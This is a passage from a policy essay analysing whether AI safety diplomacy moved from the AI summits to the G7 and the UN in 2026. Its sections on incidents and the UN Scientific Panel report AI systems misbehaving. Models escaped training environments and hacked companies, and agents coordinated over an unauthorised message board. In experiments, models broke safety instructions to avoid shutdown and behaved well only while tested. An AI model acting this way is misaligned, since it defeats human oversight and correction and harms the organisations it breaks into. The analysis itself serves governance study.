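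This case shows all four steps of the argument. Eight years passed between the start of the trade talks and the signature, so the lack of a comparable result 22 months after the Paris summit does not refute the prediction about AI. WIPO remained active and produced two new copyright treaties in 1996, which shows that an issue can move to a new forum while work on it continues in the old one. Laurence Helfer's *Regime Shifting* (2004) describes how developing countries then shifted regimes themselves, using bodies that deal with health, biodiversity and human rights to push back against TRIPS.

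The analogy with patents fails on the point that mattered most, which is who wanted the move. The United States, the world's strongest economy, wanted to move the patent talks and wanted stricter rules. On AI, the White House official Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as Perrigo reports. The trade talks also gave reluctant countries a reason to agree, since they could accept patent rules in return for chances to export textiles or farm goods. The G7, the UN and the World Economic Forum have no similar bargain ready to offer.

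Governments also have less reason to move talks away from the AI summits than the United States had at WIPO, where it faced a majority that was not going to change its mind. The summits have no votes and a new host each time, so a dissatisfied government can wait for the next one. Finally, Pfizer wanted rules to bind copiers abroad, whereas AI developers who ask for safety rules are also asking for rules on themselves. They might accept that if the same rules bound their competitors, which may be part of the appeal of the alliance that Amodei and Hassabis proposed.

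### Four other things that could happen

The talks could scatter among several small forums. Chatham House recommended this in February 2026 under the name "splintering to scale". Scientists would meet in one place, standards experts in another and campaigners for "red lines" in a third, and a bigger meeting would later adopt what works. Activity outside the summits grows whether the talks scatter or migrate, so that growth alone can't show which is happening. In a migration, the governments and companies that met at Bletchley Park would meet again somewhere else and make decisions there, whereas scattered forums would each cover part of the subject and perhaps none would have the authority to act on it.

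The talks could also disappear instead of moving elsewhere. Chatham House thought the political appetite for global cooperation was waning and noted that the United States had not backed the International AI Safety Report. If that is happening, severe risk should be missing from the official texts of the other forums as well as from the New Delhi declaration.

National governments might instead take over, through their own laws and tests or through direct talks between Washington and Beijing. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that nothing forces those countries to involve anyone else. This possibility fits the weak point in step four particularly well.

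Safety could also return to the summits, though most people who raise this are expressing a hope rather than making a forecast. In *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* (2026), the business academic Nimalan Nadesalingam urges universities to help steer the next summit back to the principles of Bletchley Park. An unnamed governance expert told Transformer that the series was worth keeping alive mainly in case something terrible happened around 2029 and everyone needed a place to meet. The AI analyst Peter Wildeford did make a forecast, arguing in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) that opinion on AI had changed every year since 2022 and would be quite different again in 2026. The forecast has held up fairly well for the general mood, given the calls from company heads to slow down, but not for the New Delhi declaration.

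Several of these outcomes could occur together. For instance, scientists might talk in scattered small meetings while governments make the decisions at home. Evidence against a move to the G7 therefore doesn't necessarily support any particular alternative.

### AI on every agenda

Much of what looks like migration has a simpler explanation. As AI systems become more powerful, international bodies start to discuss them, and would do so even if the summits had gone perfectly. Tanner and colleagues list several meetings with AI on the programme within about six weeks in the summer of 2026: the G7 in Évian, the UN and ITU meetings in Geneva, and a world AI conference and a series of Asia-Pacific digital meetings in Shanghai. The organisers of all these events are unlikely to have been responding to the failings of the Paris summit.

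AI incidents also gave governments many reasons to discuss safety that had nothing to do with the AI summits. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. The German Marshall Fund lists these incidents among the reasons AI mattered at the September meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi.

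This common-cause objection is serious, but it can be tested. If progress in AI were the whole explanation, safety should have gained ground at the summits as well. Instead, safety dropped out of the declarations between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, even as models improved enormously. Progress puts AI on an agenda but does not guarantee that severe risk will be discussed. The same comparison is not yet possible for the incidents of July 2026, because New Delhi came five months before them and the Geneva summit is not due until June 2027.

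If another forum took up work that the summits had left unfinished, that would be better evidence that safety talks had moved than a general rise in interest. Campos and Touzet point out that the Paris programme included no follow-up on the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. If another forum called in the same companies to account for those frameworks, it would be hard to attribute that to a general interest in AI. It would also be good evidence if a government said publicly that it had gone to another forum because the summits no longer worked.

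### Four tests for a forum

A forum can discuss AI every year without doing the work that Bletchley Park and Seoul did. Four tests measure how much of that work it has taken on:

- Is severe risk on the official agenda? The programme or the final text has to name dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Worried speeches and conversations in the corridors do not count.
- Who attends? The talks need the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, and the developers themselves. They also need people senior enough to decide something.
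- What specific commitments result? A commitment is specific if it names who will do what and by when, so that an outsider could later show that they had not done it.
- Does anyone check? Ideally an independent body does so with access to the evidence. Journalists and non-profits working from public documents are a weaker substitute.

The first two summits make a useful benchmark, since nobody should ask more of a successor than the summits achieved at their best.

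| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk on the agenda | Yes, as the main subject | Yes, alongside innovation and inclusivity |
| Attendance | United States, China and heads of the main developers | Mostly the same, but China only on the ministers' day |
| Specific commitments | Few: a scientific report, two more summits and a loose deal on testing | Yes: companies to publish safety frameworks by the next summit |
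| Checking | No official check | No official check |

The Seoul summit does best on commitments, but even its promises left a lot open. Cuéllar says, "We will do testing. What testing?" and then asks how far third parties would be involved and who would receive reports of serious incidents.

Neither summit passes the last test. Outsiders did some of the checking, but Wildeford points out that this only works if people care enough to shame the companies. Hardly anyone seemed to mind, for instance, when Mistral missed the deadline for its framework. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, promises in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026) to track the commitments from all the summits. That would help, but it would still be an outside check.

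A forum that matches Seoul on the first three tests has therefore taken over what the summits did, and one that also passes the fourth has improved on it. The G7 can take over only part of the work, however well it does on agenda and commitments, because China is not a member and its signature was one of the main achievements of Bletchley Park. The tests also miss any serious talks that officials hold in private without publishing anything, so a forum may score lower than it deserves.

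### Why dates matter

A forum that passes all four tests is still not a case of migration if its work on severe risk began before the summits changed, because the change cannot have caused that work. The natural dividing line is the Paris summit of February 2025, and much of the activity that people cite as a move away from the summits predates it. The G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima AI Process, issued on 30 October 2023, predates even the first summit.

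The UN's member states promised the Global Dialogue before the Paris summit, but it is easier to mistake for a response to the trade fairs because it first met in July 2026, five months after New Delhi. They made the promise in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology policy, and the General Assembly took until August 2025 to set the Dialogue up. Whether a forum could be a response to the trade fairs depends on when states decided to create it, not on when it first met.

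Campos and Touzet's historical example shows how easy it is to mistake the order of events. They suggest that a 1955 Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War shared technical knowledge, led to an international forum for nuclear governance. If they mean the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, President Eisenhower had already proposed it in December 1953. The conference may still have built the trust that helped the agency succeed.

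A forum's early start does not completely rule out migration, since an existing forum can take on new tasks. If the G7 had begun to review companies' safety frameworks in 2026, for instance, that work could have migrated there even though the Hiroshima AI Process is older. Each new task therefore needs its own start date. February 2025 is also a slightly imprecise cutoff. The Seoul summit had widened its agenda in May 2024, and France had announced a broader summit well before it took place, so an alert official could have started looking elsewhere some months early, though not in October 2023, before the first summit had met.

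## Did it move to the G7?

The G7 has had a code of conduct for AI developers since 2023, too early for it to be a response to the trade fairs. In June 2026, G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of the biggest AI companies, who asked them to set up a new international body for AI standards. The lunch was late enough to be a response, but by early December 2026 the G7 had not created the body.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

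The code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process lists eleven voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. It says developers should test a system before releasing it, partly with independent testers, and watch for misuse and accidents afterwards. They should also publish what the system can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect the model from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. The dangers they should test for are close to those on the Bletchley Park list and include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves.

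At first nobody could tell who was following the code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that researches economic policy, to find a way to monitor compliance (UK government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024). The OECD opened its reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Developers fill in a questionnaire on how they assess risks, report incidents and share information, and the OECD publishes the answers online. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists thirteen companies that committed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

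The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026, mainly to attract smaller organisations. According to the OECD (2026), the new questionnaire is simpler and covers newer technology such as AI agents. It also asks different questions of those who develop models, those who build applications on them and those who only use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to fill it in, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as a school and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Anthropic and Google were not on the list, although they could still report later.

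The number of published reports rose from 19 in the first round to 31 under the new version by October 2026, according to the Japanese news article *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (Akinai, 2026). This growth means little for severe risk, because a reporting company such as a transport operator will never train a frontier model. The companies also write the reports themselves, and nobody inspects their systems to check the answers. The framework's one advantage over the Seoul commitments is that companies of the same type answer the same questions, so outsiders can compare them.

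The later work on the code did not migrate from the summits either. The G7 requested the reporting framework in 2024, and the OECD opened it three days before the Paris summit began. The 2026 version is recent enough to be a case of migration, but the OECD designed it to reach more organisations, not to take over work the summits had dropped.

### The lunch at Évian

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the leaders in Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June. On the last day they had a working lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Its theme was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

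Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang of Meta all came to the summit. So did the heads of smaller AI companies from the other G7 countries: Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Synthesia from Britain, Domyn from Italy and Sakana AI from Japan. President Trump brought three members of his cabinet. The leaders of Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea were also guests.

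Five days earlier, the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone. The other governments therefore arrived more worried about losing access to American AI than about catastrophic risk. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks about giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models.

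Altman, the first of the executives to speak, proposed an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are, and give governments a place to cooperate. Afterwards he said AI safety should not be left to technology companies, SecurityWeek reports.

Amodei and Hassabis wanted a coalition led by the United States. According to one account Constantin relays, Amodei suggested that its members cooperate against AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism, arrange access to frontier models, and trade in chips and other critical components without China. Hassabis called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies.

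These proposals overlap, but they differ on who would belong. Standards cannot be globally accepted if China has no part in them. OpenAI seems to have had a narrower group in mind than Altman's wording suggests. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, spoke afterwards of a forum for "the different democratic countries".

The leaders' reactions were friendly. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) adds that he compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney chaired for seven years. Lehane said countries and companies were "coalescing" around the idea. But the lunch was private, and these accounts come from OpenAI, which was promoting its own proposal, and from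 anonymous sources.

In his closing remarks, published as *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), Macron said the leaders had agreed to build a "platform for discussion and cooperation" among democracies, which would set common standards for frontier models and share information on security. Ministers would finalise it in September. He did not say that the United States would lead it. He had called the American ban a "strictly nationalist" reaction, though he welcomed Washington's view that frontier models were dangerous.

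Lehane also hoped that common standards would help to secure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". This could become a bargain like the one that moved patents into the trade system, with other countries accepting American-led safety standards in return for continued use of American models. At Évian it was only an idea, and it would depend on the US government keeping its side of the bargain. The US government had just shown that it could cut off its allies without notice.

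Companies also pursued business at the G7. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, said the company's focus there was extending its partnerships to all the member countries. Tanner and colleagues see the lunch as continuing what France did at its own AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where it also put company heads beside heads of government. On that view, the G7 meeting copied the Paris summit more than it replaced it.

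### What the leaders adopted

The leaders issued nine joint statements in Évian, none of them about frontier AI. Macron listed their subjects as geopolitics, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical minerals, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and the safety of children online.

The statement on children covers AI most directly. The leaders want, among other things, chatbots that suit the user's age and joint action by countries against AI-generated images of child abuse. These measures address real harms that governments can act on now, but not the dangers that brought governments to Bletchley Park.

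The G7 leaders mention frontier AI in passing. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes a passage in which they rely on the G7 Cyber Expert Group to share information and find good practices "in light of the recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models". The group's members are cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities. They are qualified to assess whether an AI system could break into a bank, but not whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Elsewhere the leaders agreed to common standards for assessing AI models and algorithms, but they set no deadline and made nobody responsible for writing them.

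The leaders' texts also left out the Hiroshima process, although the G7's digital ministers had praised it less than three weeks earlier. The ministers' declaration of 29 May was also more direct about danger, recognising that people might misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". The Trump administration agreed to that text, which suggests that it objects more to global governance than to any mention of severe risk. But the ministers did not mention loss of control, and they promised little beyond further discussions on how to compare risk assessments.

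### Kirton and Wheeler on the companies' offer

John Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, thought the session "highly significant". Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, notes that G7 leaders had held a formal summit session with business executives only once before, when they met the heads of internet companies in Deauville in 2011. Two shocks had made them take AI seriously. Anthropic's Mythos model had revealed how weak their cybersecurity was, and the American ban had shown the other members how dependent they were. Kirton argues that the members' interests now converge. The United States needs its allies' help to protect its networks and stay ahead of China, while the companies would rather follow one set of rules than eight.

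Kirton also argues that the G7 keeps its commitments. By the group's own count, members have complied with 74% of their commitments on AI and quantum computing, and the United States with 76%. For the digital commitments made at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, average compliance was 91%.

These percentages are less impressive than they look. The G7 Research Group gives a member +1 for keeping a commitment, 0 for partly keeping it and −1 for failing. It then converts the average to a percentage, so a government that only partly kept every promise would score 50%. The content of the promises matters even more. At Kananaskis the leaders concentrated on getting businesses, especially small firms, and public services to adopt AI, according to *G7 France*, a volume published for the Évian summit. A government can score well on that without doing anything about a dangerous model. The figures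 do show that G7 members usually act on what they sign, so a specific promise on frontier AI would be worth having, but they did not make one in Évian.

Kirton published this assessment the day before the lunch, so it is a forecast, and it was right that the Americans and the companies would be willing to discuss a common approach. Bitter, who also writes for the G7 Research Group, was still positive a month later, finding that Évian had a smaller share of digital commitments than Kananaskis but made up for it in substance. However, much of that substance was the conversation itself.

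Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, was more suspicious of the companies. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he argues that they mainly wanted to avoid different rules in different countries. Amodei had urged the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Wheeler would accept the offer if governments and civil society helped write the standards, governments oversaw the process, and the standards were enforceable. Otherwise, governments could appear to be acting while companies regulated themselves.

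Wheeler's best precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore the standards can be blacklisted, which makes it harder for them to do business with foreign banks. Wheeler also cites the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, but wrongly credits G7 leaders with creating it after the 2008 crisis. Central bankers founded it in 1974. Its strictest standards did follow the crisis, and national regulators enforce them.

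Wheeler mainly wants to regulate how companies compete, such as whether the big ones give smaller developers access to computing power. Such rules would do little about biological weapons. The point about enforcement still applies to safety, as the fate of the Seoul commitments shows.

### What became of the proposed forum

The idea grew more ambitious in September, when Carney said that a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board would make sense. On 22 September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed such a board with G7 counterparts, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The board would evaluate AI models before their release. None of the summits had created anything comparable, since the testing deal at Bletchley Park relied on each company's goodwill.

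The result a month later was much smaller. G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October, with AI security as one of two topics, and the French presidency issued a chair's statement. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It also covers loss of control, which the ministers' declaration in May did not. As Akinai reports, the ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release, and the statement calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

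The statement mentions the option of a high-level group, instead of a stability board, to coordinate four existing G7 channels. These channels deal separately with digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. The ministers did not decide to create the group. They preferred to build on existing work, including the Hiroshima reporting framework and an international network of government bodies that test AI.

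The mention of loss of control is progress. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems in July, which probably made the subject harder to avoid. But a chair's statement is weaker than a joint declaration, because the chairing country issues it in its own name.

On 9 November, Macron brought together a different group for a meeting on AI safety, with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers attending, many of them by video. It was not a G7 meeting. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) places it under another French initiative, Global Tech Thinkers. The participants produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which lists the Évian lunch among the efforts it builds on.

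The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a slightly different early count and reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Germany and Italy are not on the Dutch list either, so only four of the seven G7 countries signed.

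The Paris Call is the strongest text to come out of this process. The signatories name cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The companies promise to

- disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
- support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk";
- build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use.

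Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and everyone commits to sharing information about serious incidents. The shutdown promise is useful because a model can be dangerous before release, as the July break-ins showed.

However, the declaration is vague on the most important points. It sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and on cross-border incident reporting the signatories go no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. The companies that signed include Mistral, which had missed its Seoul deadline.

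The meeting is still some evidence that safety talks moved. The signatories cited the Seoul commitments and addressed dangers left out of the statement from the Paris summit, which Macron had also hosted 21 months earlier. They did not ask the companies to account for their promises in Seoul, which would have been stronger evidence.

### The G20

The G20 includes the whole G7 as well as China, India, Brazil and other large economies, so it could in principle fill the biggest gap in the G7's membership. Its leaders, including those of the United States and China, endorsed AI principles in 2019. The principles are broad and voluntary, and predate the concern about frontier models.

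The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026. Its three themes are new technologies, cutting regulation and securing energy supplies, which suggests more interest in promoting AI than in restraining it. Solomon still discussed AI safety with other G20 countries in September. The leaders were not due to meet until mid-December, so the main results of the American presidency were still to come.

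After the Paris meeting, Britain wanted to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). That would put the question to both the United States and China, either of which could block an agreement because the G20 works by consensus.

### A small club without China

The G7 has several advantages as a forum for talks about dangerous models. It is small enough for its leaders to sit around one table and talk privately. Nearly all the leading developers outside China are based in its member countries, so these governments could turn an agreement into law and apply it to those companies. Many of the members are also military allies, so they already have ways to share secrets.

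China's absence limits what such an agreement could achieve. Chinese developers, who also have customers outside China, would not have to follow the standards. Tanner and colleagues report that some firms were already turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or too expensive. A G7 company could also argue, as companies have before, that it cannot slow down while competitors carry on. Bitter adds that a framework that excludes China would have little legitimacy as a global one.

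For some people at Évian, leaving China out was part of the purpose. Amodei's coalition would exclude it from the chip trade, and Kirton says G7 leaders are united partly by wanting to stop China from winning the AI race. Such a coalition might make its members safer by slowing a rival, but it could not replace the agreement with China at Bletchley Park.

The G7 could invite China. On 11 June, six days before the lunch, its members held a video conference with China about imbalances in the world economy, which Macron called the first of its kind in over twenty years. China also belongs to the financial bodies that Carney and Wheeler take as models. It sits on the Financial Stability Board, and in 2007 it joined the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 had founded eighteen years earlier. A standards body for AI could start among democracies and expand in the same way, though eighteen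 years is a long time given how fast AI is developing.

The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will decide whether to pursue the high-level group. It could set up a standards body more easily than France could, especially one under American leadership. It could also drop the idea, and it did not sign the Paris Call.

### The four tests

The table applies the tests to the G7's own work and to the Paris Call, which grew partly out of it.

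| | Hiroshima AI Process | Évian summit, June 2026 | G7 ministers, October 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk on the agenda | Yes, in the code of conduct | Barely: cybersecurity, in passing | Yes, including loss of control | Yes, including loss of control |
| Attendance | G7 governments; many leading developers report | G7 leaders and heads of the main Western developers; no China | G7 ministers; no China | Nine countries and nine companies signed; not the United States, China, Google or Meta |
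| Specific commitments | Some actions for developers, all voluntary | None on frontier AI | None; a high-level group is an option | Some, without deadlines |
| Checking | Companies report on themselves | None | None | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |

None of the four matches the Seoul commitments, which had a fixed deadline and a Chinese signatory. Évian brought together the right people, but only from one side of the world, and produced no result on frontier AI. The October meeting and the Paris Call had better agendas, but ministers made no commitments at the meeting and the United States did not join the Paris Call.

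Everything from Évian onwards happened late enough to be a response to the trade fairs, but people gave other reasons for it. Kirton traces the leaders' interest to the Mythos model and the American ban, both of which would have alarmed them however well the New Delhi summit had gone. The best argument that the talks moved is that governments raised these worries at the G7 and then at a special meeting in Paris, instead of saving them for the Geneva summit in June 2027. But that summit was a year away when the leaders met in Évian, and a government that has just lost access to an important technology is unlikely to wait that long.

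## Did it move to the United Nations?

The UN has set up two AI bodies since the Paris summit, a panel of 40 experts and a forum open to every government. The experts have described severe risk as plainly as anyone did at Bletchley Park. Governments at the forum, which met in Geneva in July 2026, talked mostly about other things. In September, ministers at the Security Council discussed loss of control over AI, which is the best evidence that safety talks have moved to the UN.

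### How the UN's work on AI began

The secretary-general's advisory body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The body found that none of the hundreds of existing guides, frameworks and principles was truly global, and that whole parts of the world were left out of the talks. It recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the member states promised both that same month in the Global Digital Compact.

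The General Assembly kept the promise with resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The United States nevertheless voiced its opposition in the Security Council the day before the UN launched the Dialogue that September, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

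The promise predates the Paris summit and responded to the advisory body's concern that too few countries took part in international talks on AI. The complaint about trade fairs is different, because people who want safety talks to leave the summits think the summits have become too broad.

### The Scientific Panel

The members of the UN Scientific Panel serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. Two come from the United States and two from China, but most come from countries with no frontier developer. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Panel's mandate lasts three years.

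The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) presented the panel's first findings on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened. Much of it is about health, jobs, schools and languages. On severe risk, the panel's members write that the gap between what AI can do and what people can do to manage it "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They also write that AI could help beginners do harm in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology.

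The Panel also found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. No scientific result guarantees that an AI agent, a system that pursues goals with little supervision, will follow its instructions, and there is growing evidence of agents failing to do so. In laboratory experiments, models broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Testing may miss such behaviour because a model that can detect a test can behave well until it ends. Leading models are getting better at detecting tests.

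Some of the findings concern work the Seoul summit left unfinished. Companies have begun to hold back models that cross a risk threshold, but they set the thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them. They also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. Medicines and aircraft have to pass independent assessment, but the Panel concludes that assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

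The Panel makes no recommendations. Like the UN's climate panel, it has a mandate to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs argued that policy advice would politicise the evidence. Leaving out recommendations probably helped 40 people from very different countries agree on such a stark text, but it also lets governments welcome the findings and do nothing about them. The Panel itself describes an "evidence dilemma", in which proof of a danger may arrive too late to act on. Governments that wait for more reports could easily run into this problem.

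Individual members can go further. Qinghua Lu, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, told the Dialogue that independent outsiders should take part in evaluating AI systems. In the Seoul commitments, the companies chose the risk threshold, but Lu said the government should set it and nobody should be allowed to deploy a system that exceeds it.

The Panel can also react quickly. In the summer it planned short briefs on the environment, child safety and whether existing rules work. By September it had also published one on AI agents that act against their developers' intentions. The brief described how the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

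### Is the Panel independent?

The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) records that Secretary-General António Guterres introduced the Panel's report by calling its authors the first global, "fully independent" scientific body of their kind. Tanner and colleagues list a critique by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors, which appeared in Tech Policy Press a week later. It concludes, in its title, that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". Dignum, a professor at Umeå University in Sweden, had taken part in the process herself, moderating a discussion at the Dialogue the day before.

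In the Panel's report, the members declare that they serve in a personal capacity, that they alone decided what to include, and that the text does not represent the views of the UN. This declaration addresses pressure from governments and UN officials, but not the influence of money or of members' other employers. The Panel has donors, whom it lists at the end of the report. The European Union told the Dialogue that it was critical for the Panel to work free of outside pressure, according to *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

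Doubt about whether AI companies influenced the panel matters less for its findings on severe risk. The panel wrote that safety depends on the companies' goodwill, which a panel under their influence would be very unlikely to write.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met at the Palexpo convention centre in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to the co-chairs' summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 people. By either count, about six times as many countries came as had gone to Bletchley Park.

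The programme had four themes:

- the opportunities AI offers and its wider effects on society;
- the divide between countries that have AI and those that do not;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- human rights, transparency and human oversight.

Guterres put safety first among the things governments had to get right. Rebecca Finlay, who heads Partnership on AI and co-chaired the safety session, recalled that he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. That would go well beyond anything the summits achieved. He also proposed a pledge on child safety, controls on autonomous weapons and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. In *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, Zhang (2026) stresses Guterres's appeal to protect children from manipulation and abuse.

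The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who talked about AI adoption and economic growth. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* (Richardson, 2026), a participant's account, adds that Strickland wanted industry to help shape standards because companies often understand AI better than governments do. Shortly before, a State Department official had said that the United States opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026).

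Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official speaking for the EU, warned of a "race to the bottom" in which developers pursue advances regardless of the consequences. He said recent events in frontier AI showed the need to share information quickly across borders. He mentioned attacks on power grids but not biological weapons or loss of control. He also described an "AI-first approach" and Europe's plans for new computing centres, so the statement was partly about competitiveness.

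Richardson reports that several other leaders were more worried. They warned that the top companies were moving towards AI that improves itself, with less and less human control, and argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds.

### Three hours on safety

The Dialogue's session on safety, held on the second morning, is the clearest evidence of how it handled the subject. The resolution lists safe AI and the compatibility of national rules as separate topics, but the United Nations programme shows that the organisers combined them in one theme. Compatibility took up most of the session. A facilitator from WIPO, the UN's patent agency, compared making national rules compatible to making adapters for different electrical plugs.

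Compatibility is relevant to safety. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates pointed out that if an AI system fails in one country, regulators elsewhere have no guaranteed way to hear of it before the same failure happens in their own countries. The co-chair from Costa Rica proposed that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the 2027 session. This was one of the more practical ideas of the morning, but countries were not required to adopt it.

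According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, only a few speakers dwelt on severe risk. France's delegate wanted independent evaluation of models before release, and said that companies were withdrawing models because they were too dangerous to put in anyone's hands. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, called for red lines and shared standards for AI agents. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report spoke about biological weapons and systems that humans cannot stop.

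Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights group WITNESS, argued against making such dangers the priority. Gregory said that people instinctively think of catastrophe when they hear "safe, secure, and trustworthy", but that the most widespread harm is already happening. People no longer know which images and recordings are real, Gregory argued, and every other safeguard depends on their knowing. This is a good argument for giving disinformation a large share of the UN's attention, but a weaker one for neglecting severe risk, because governments need to act before a catastrophe becomes widespread.

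The format would have made detailed work difficult in any case. Panellists had three minutes each, and the moderator kept strict time. At one point the organisers asked everyone in the hall to find a stranger and agree on a single priority within four minutes. Some people could not attend. A speaker from an Indian research centre stood in for a colleague who had not got a visa in time.

The Dialogue ended without a negotiated declaration. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary instead, in which they saw agreement emerging on four points. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's technology office, these are that

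- AI holds great promise if countries weigh it against the risks and build the capacity to use it;
- deep divides in computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation;
- human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout an AI system's life;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four points mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, although the Panel had presented its findings on all three in the same building.

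### Why governments and everyone else disagreed

In the six-month consultation before the Dialogue, governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first, which helps to explain this result. The Panel's report cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

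China, which has frontier developers, sides with these countries. Its ambassador told the Dialogue that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that capacity-building should be the focus, according to *中方代表在联合国人工智能治理全球对话首次会议上发言* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

The split counts against the prediction, because only states can pass a UN resolution or extend a mandate, while companies, scientists and campaigners can send submissions and make speeches. In the General Assembly, a government that mainly wants rules for dangerous models would face a majority with other priorities. The United States faced such a majority at WIPO and went elsewhere, and that government might do the same.

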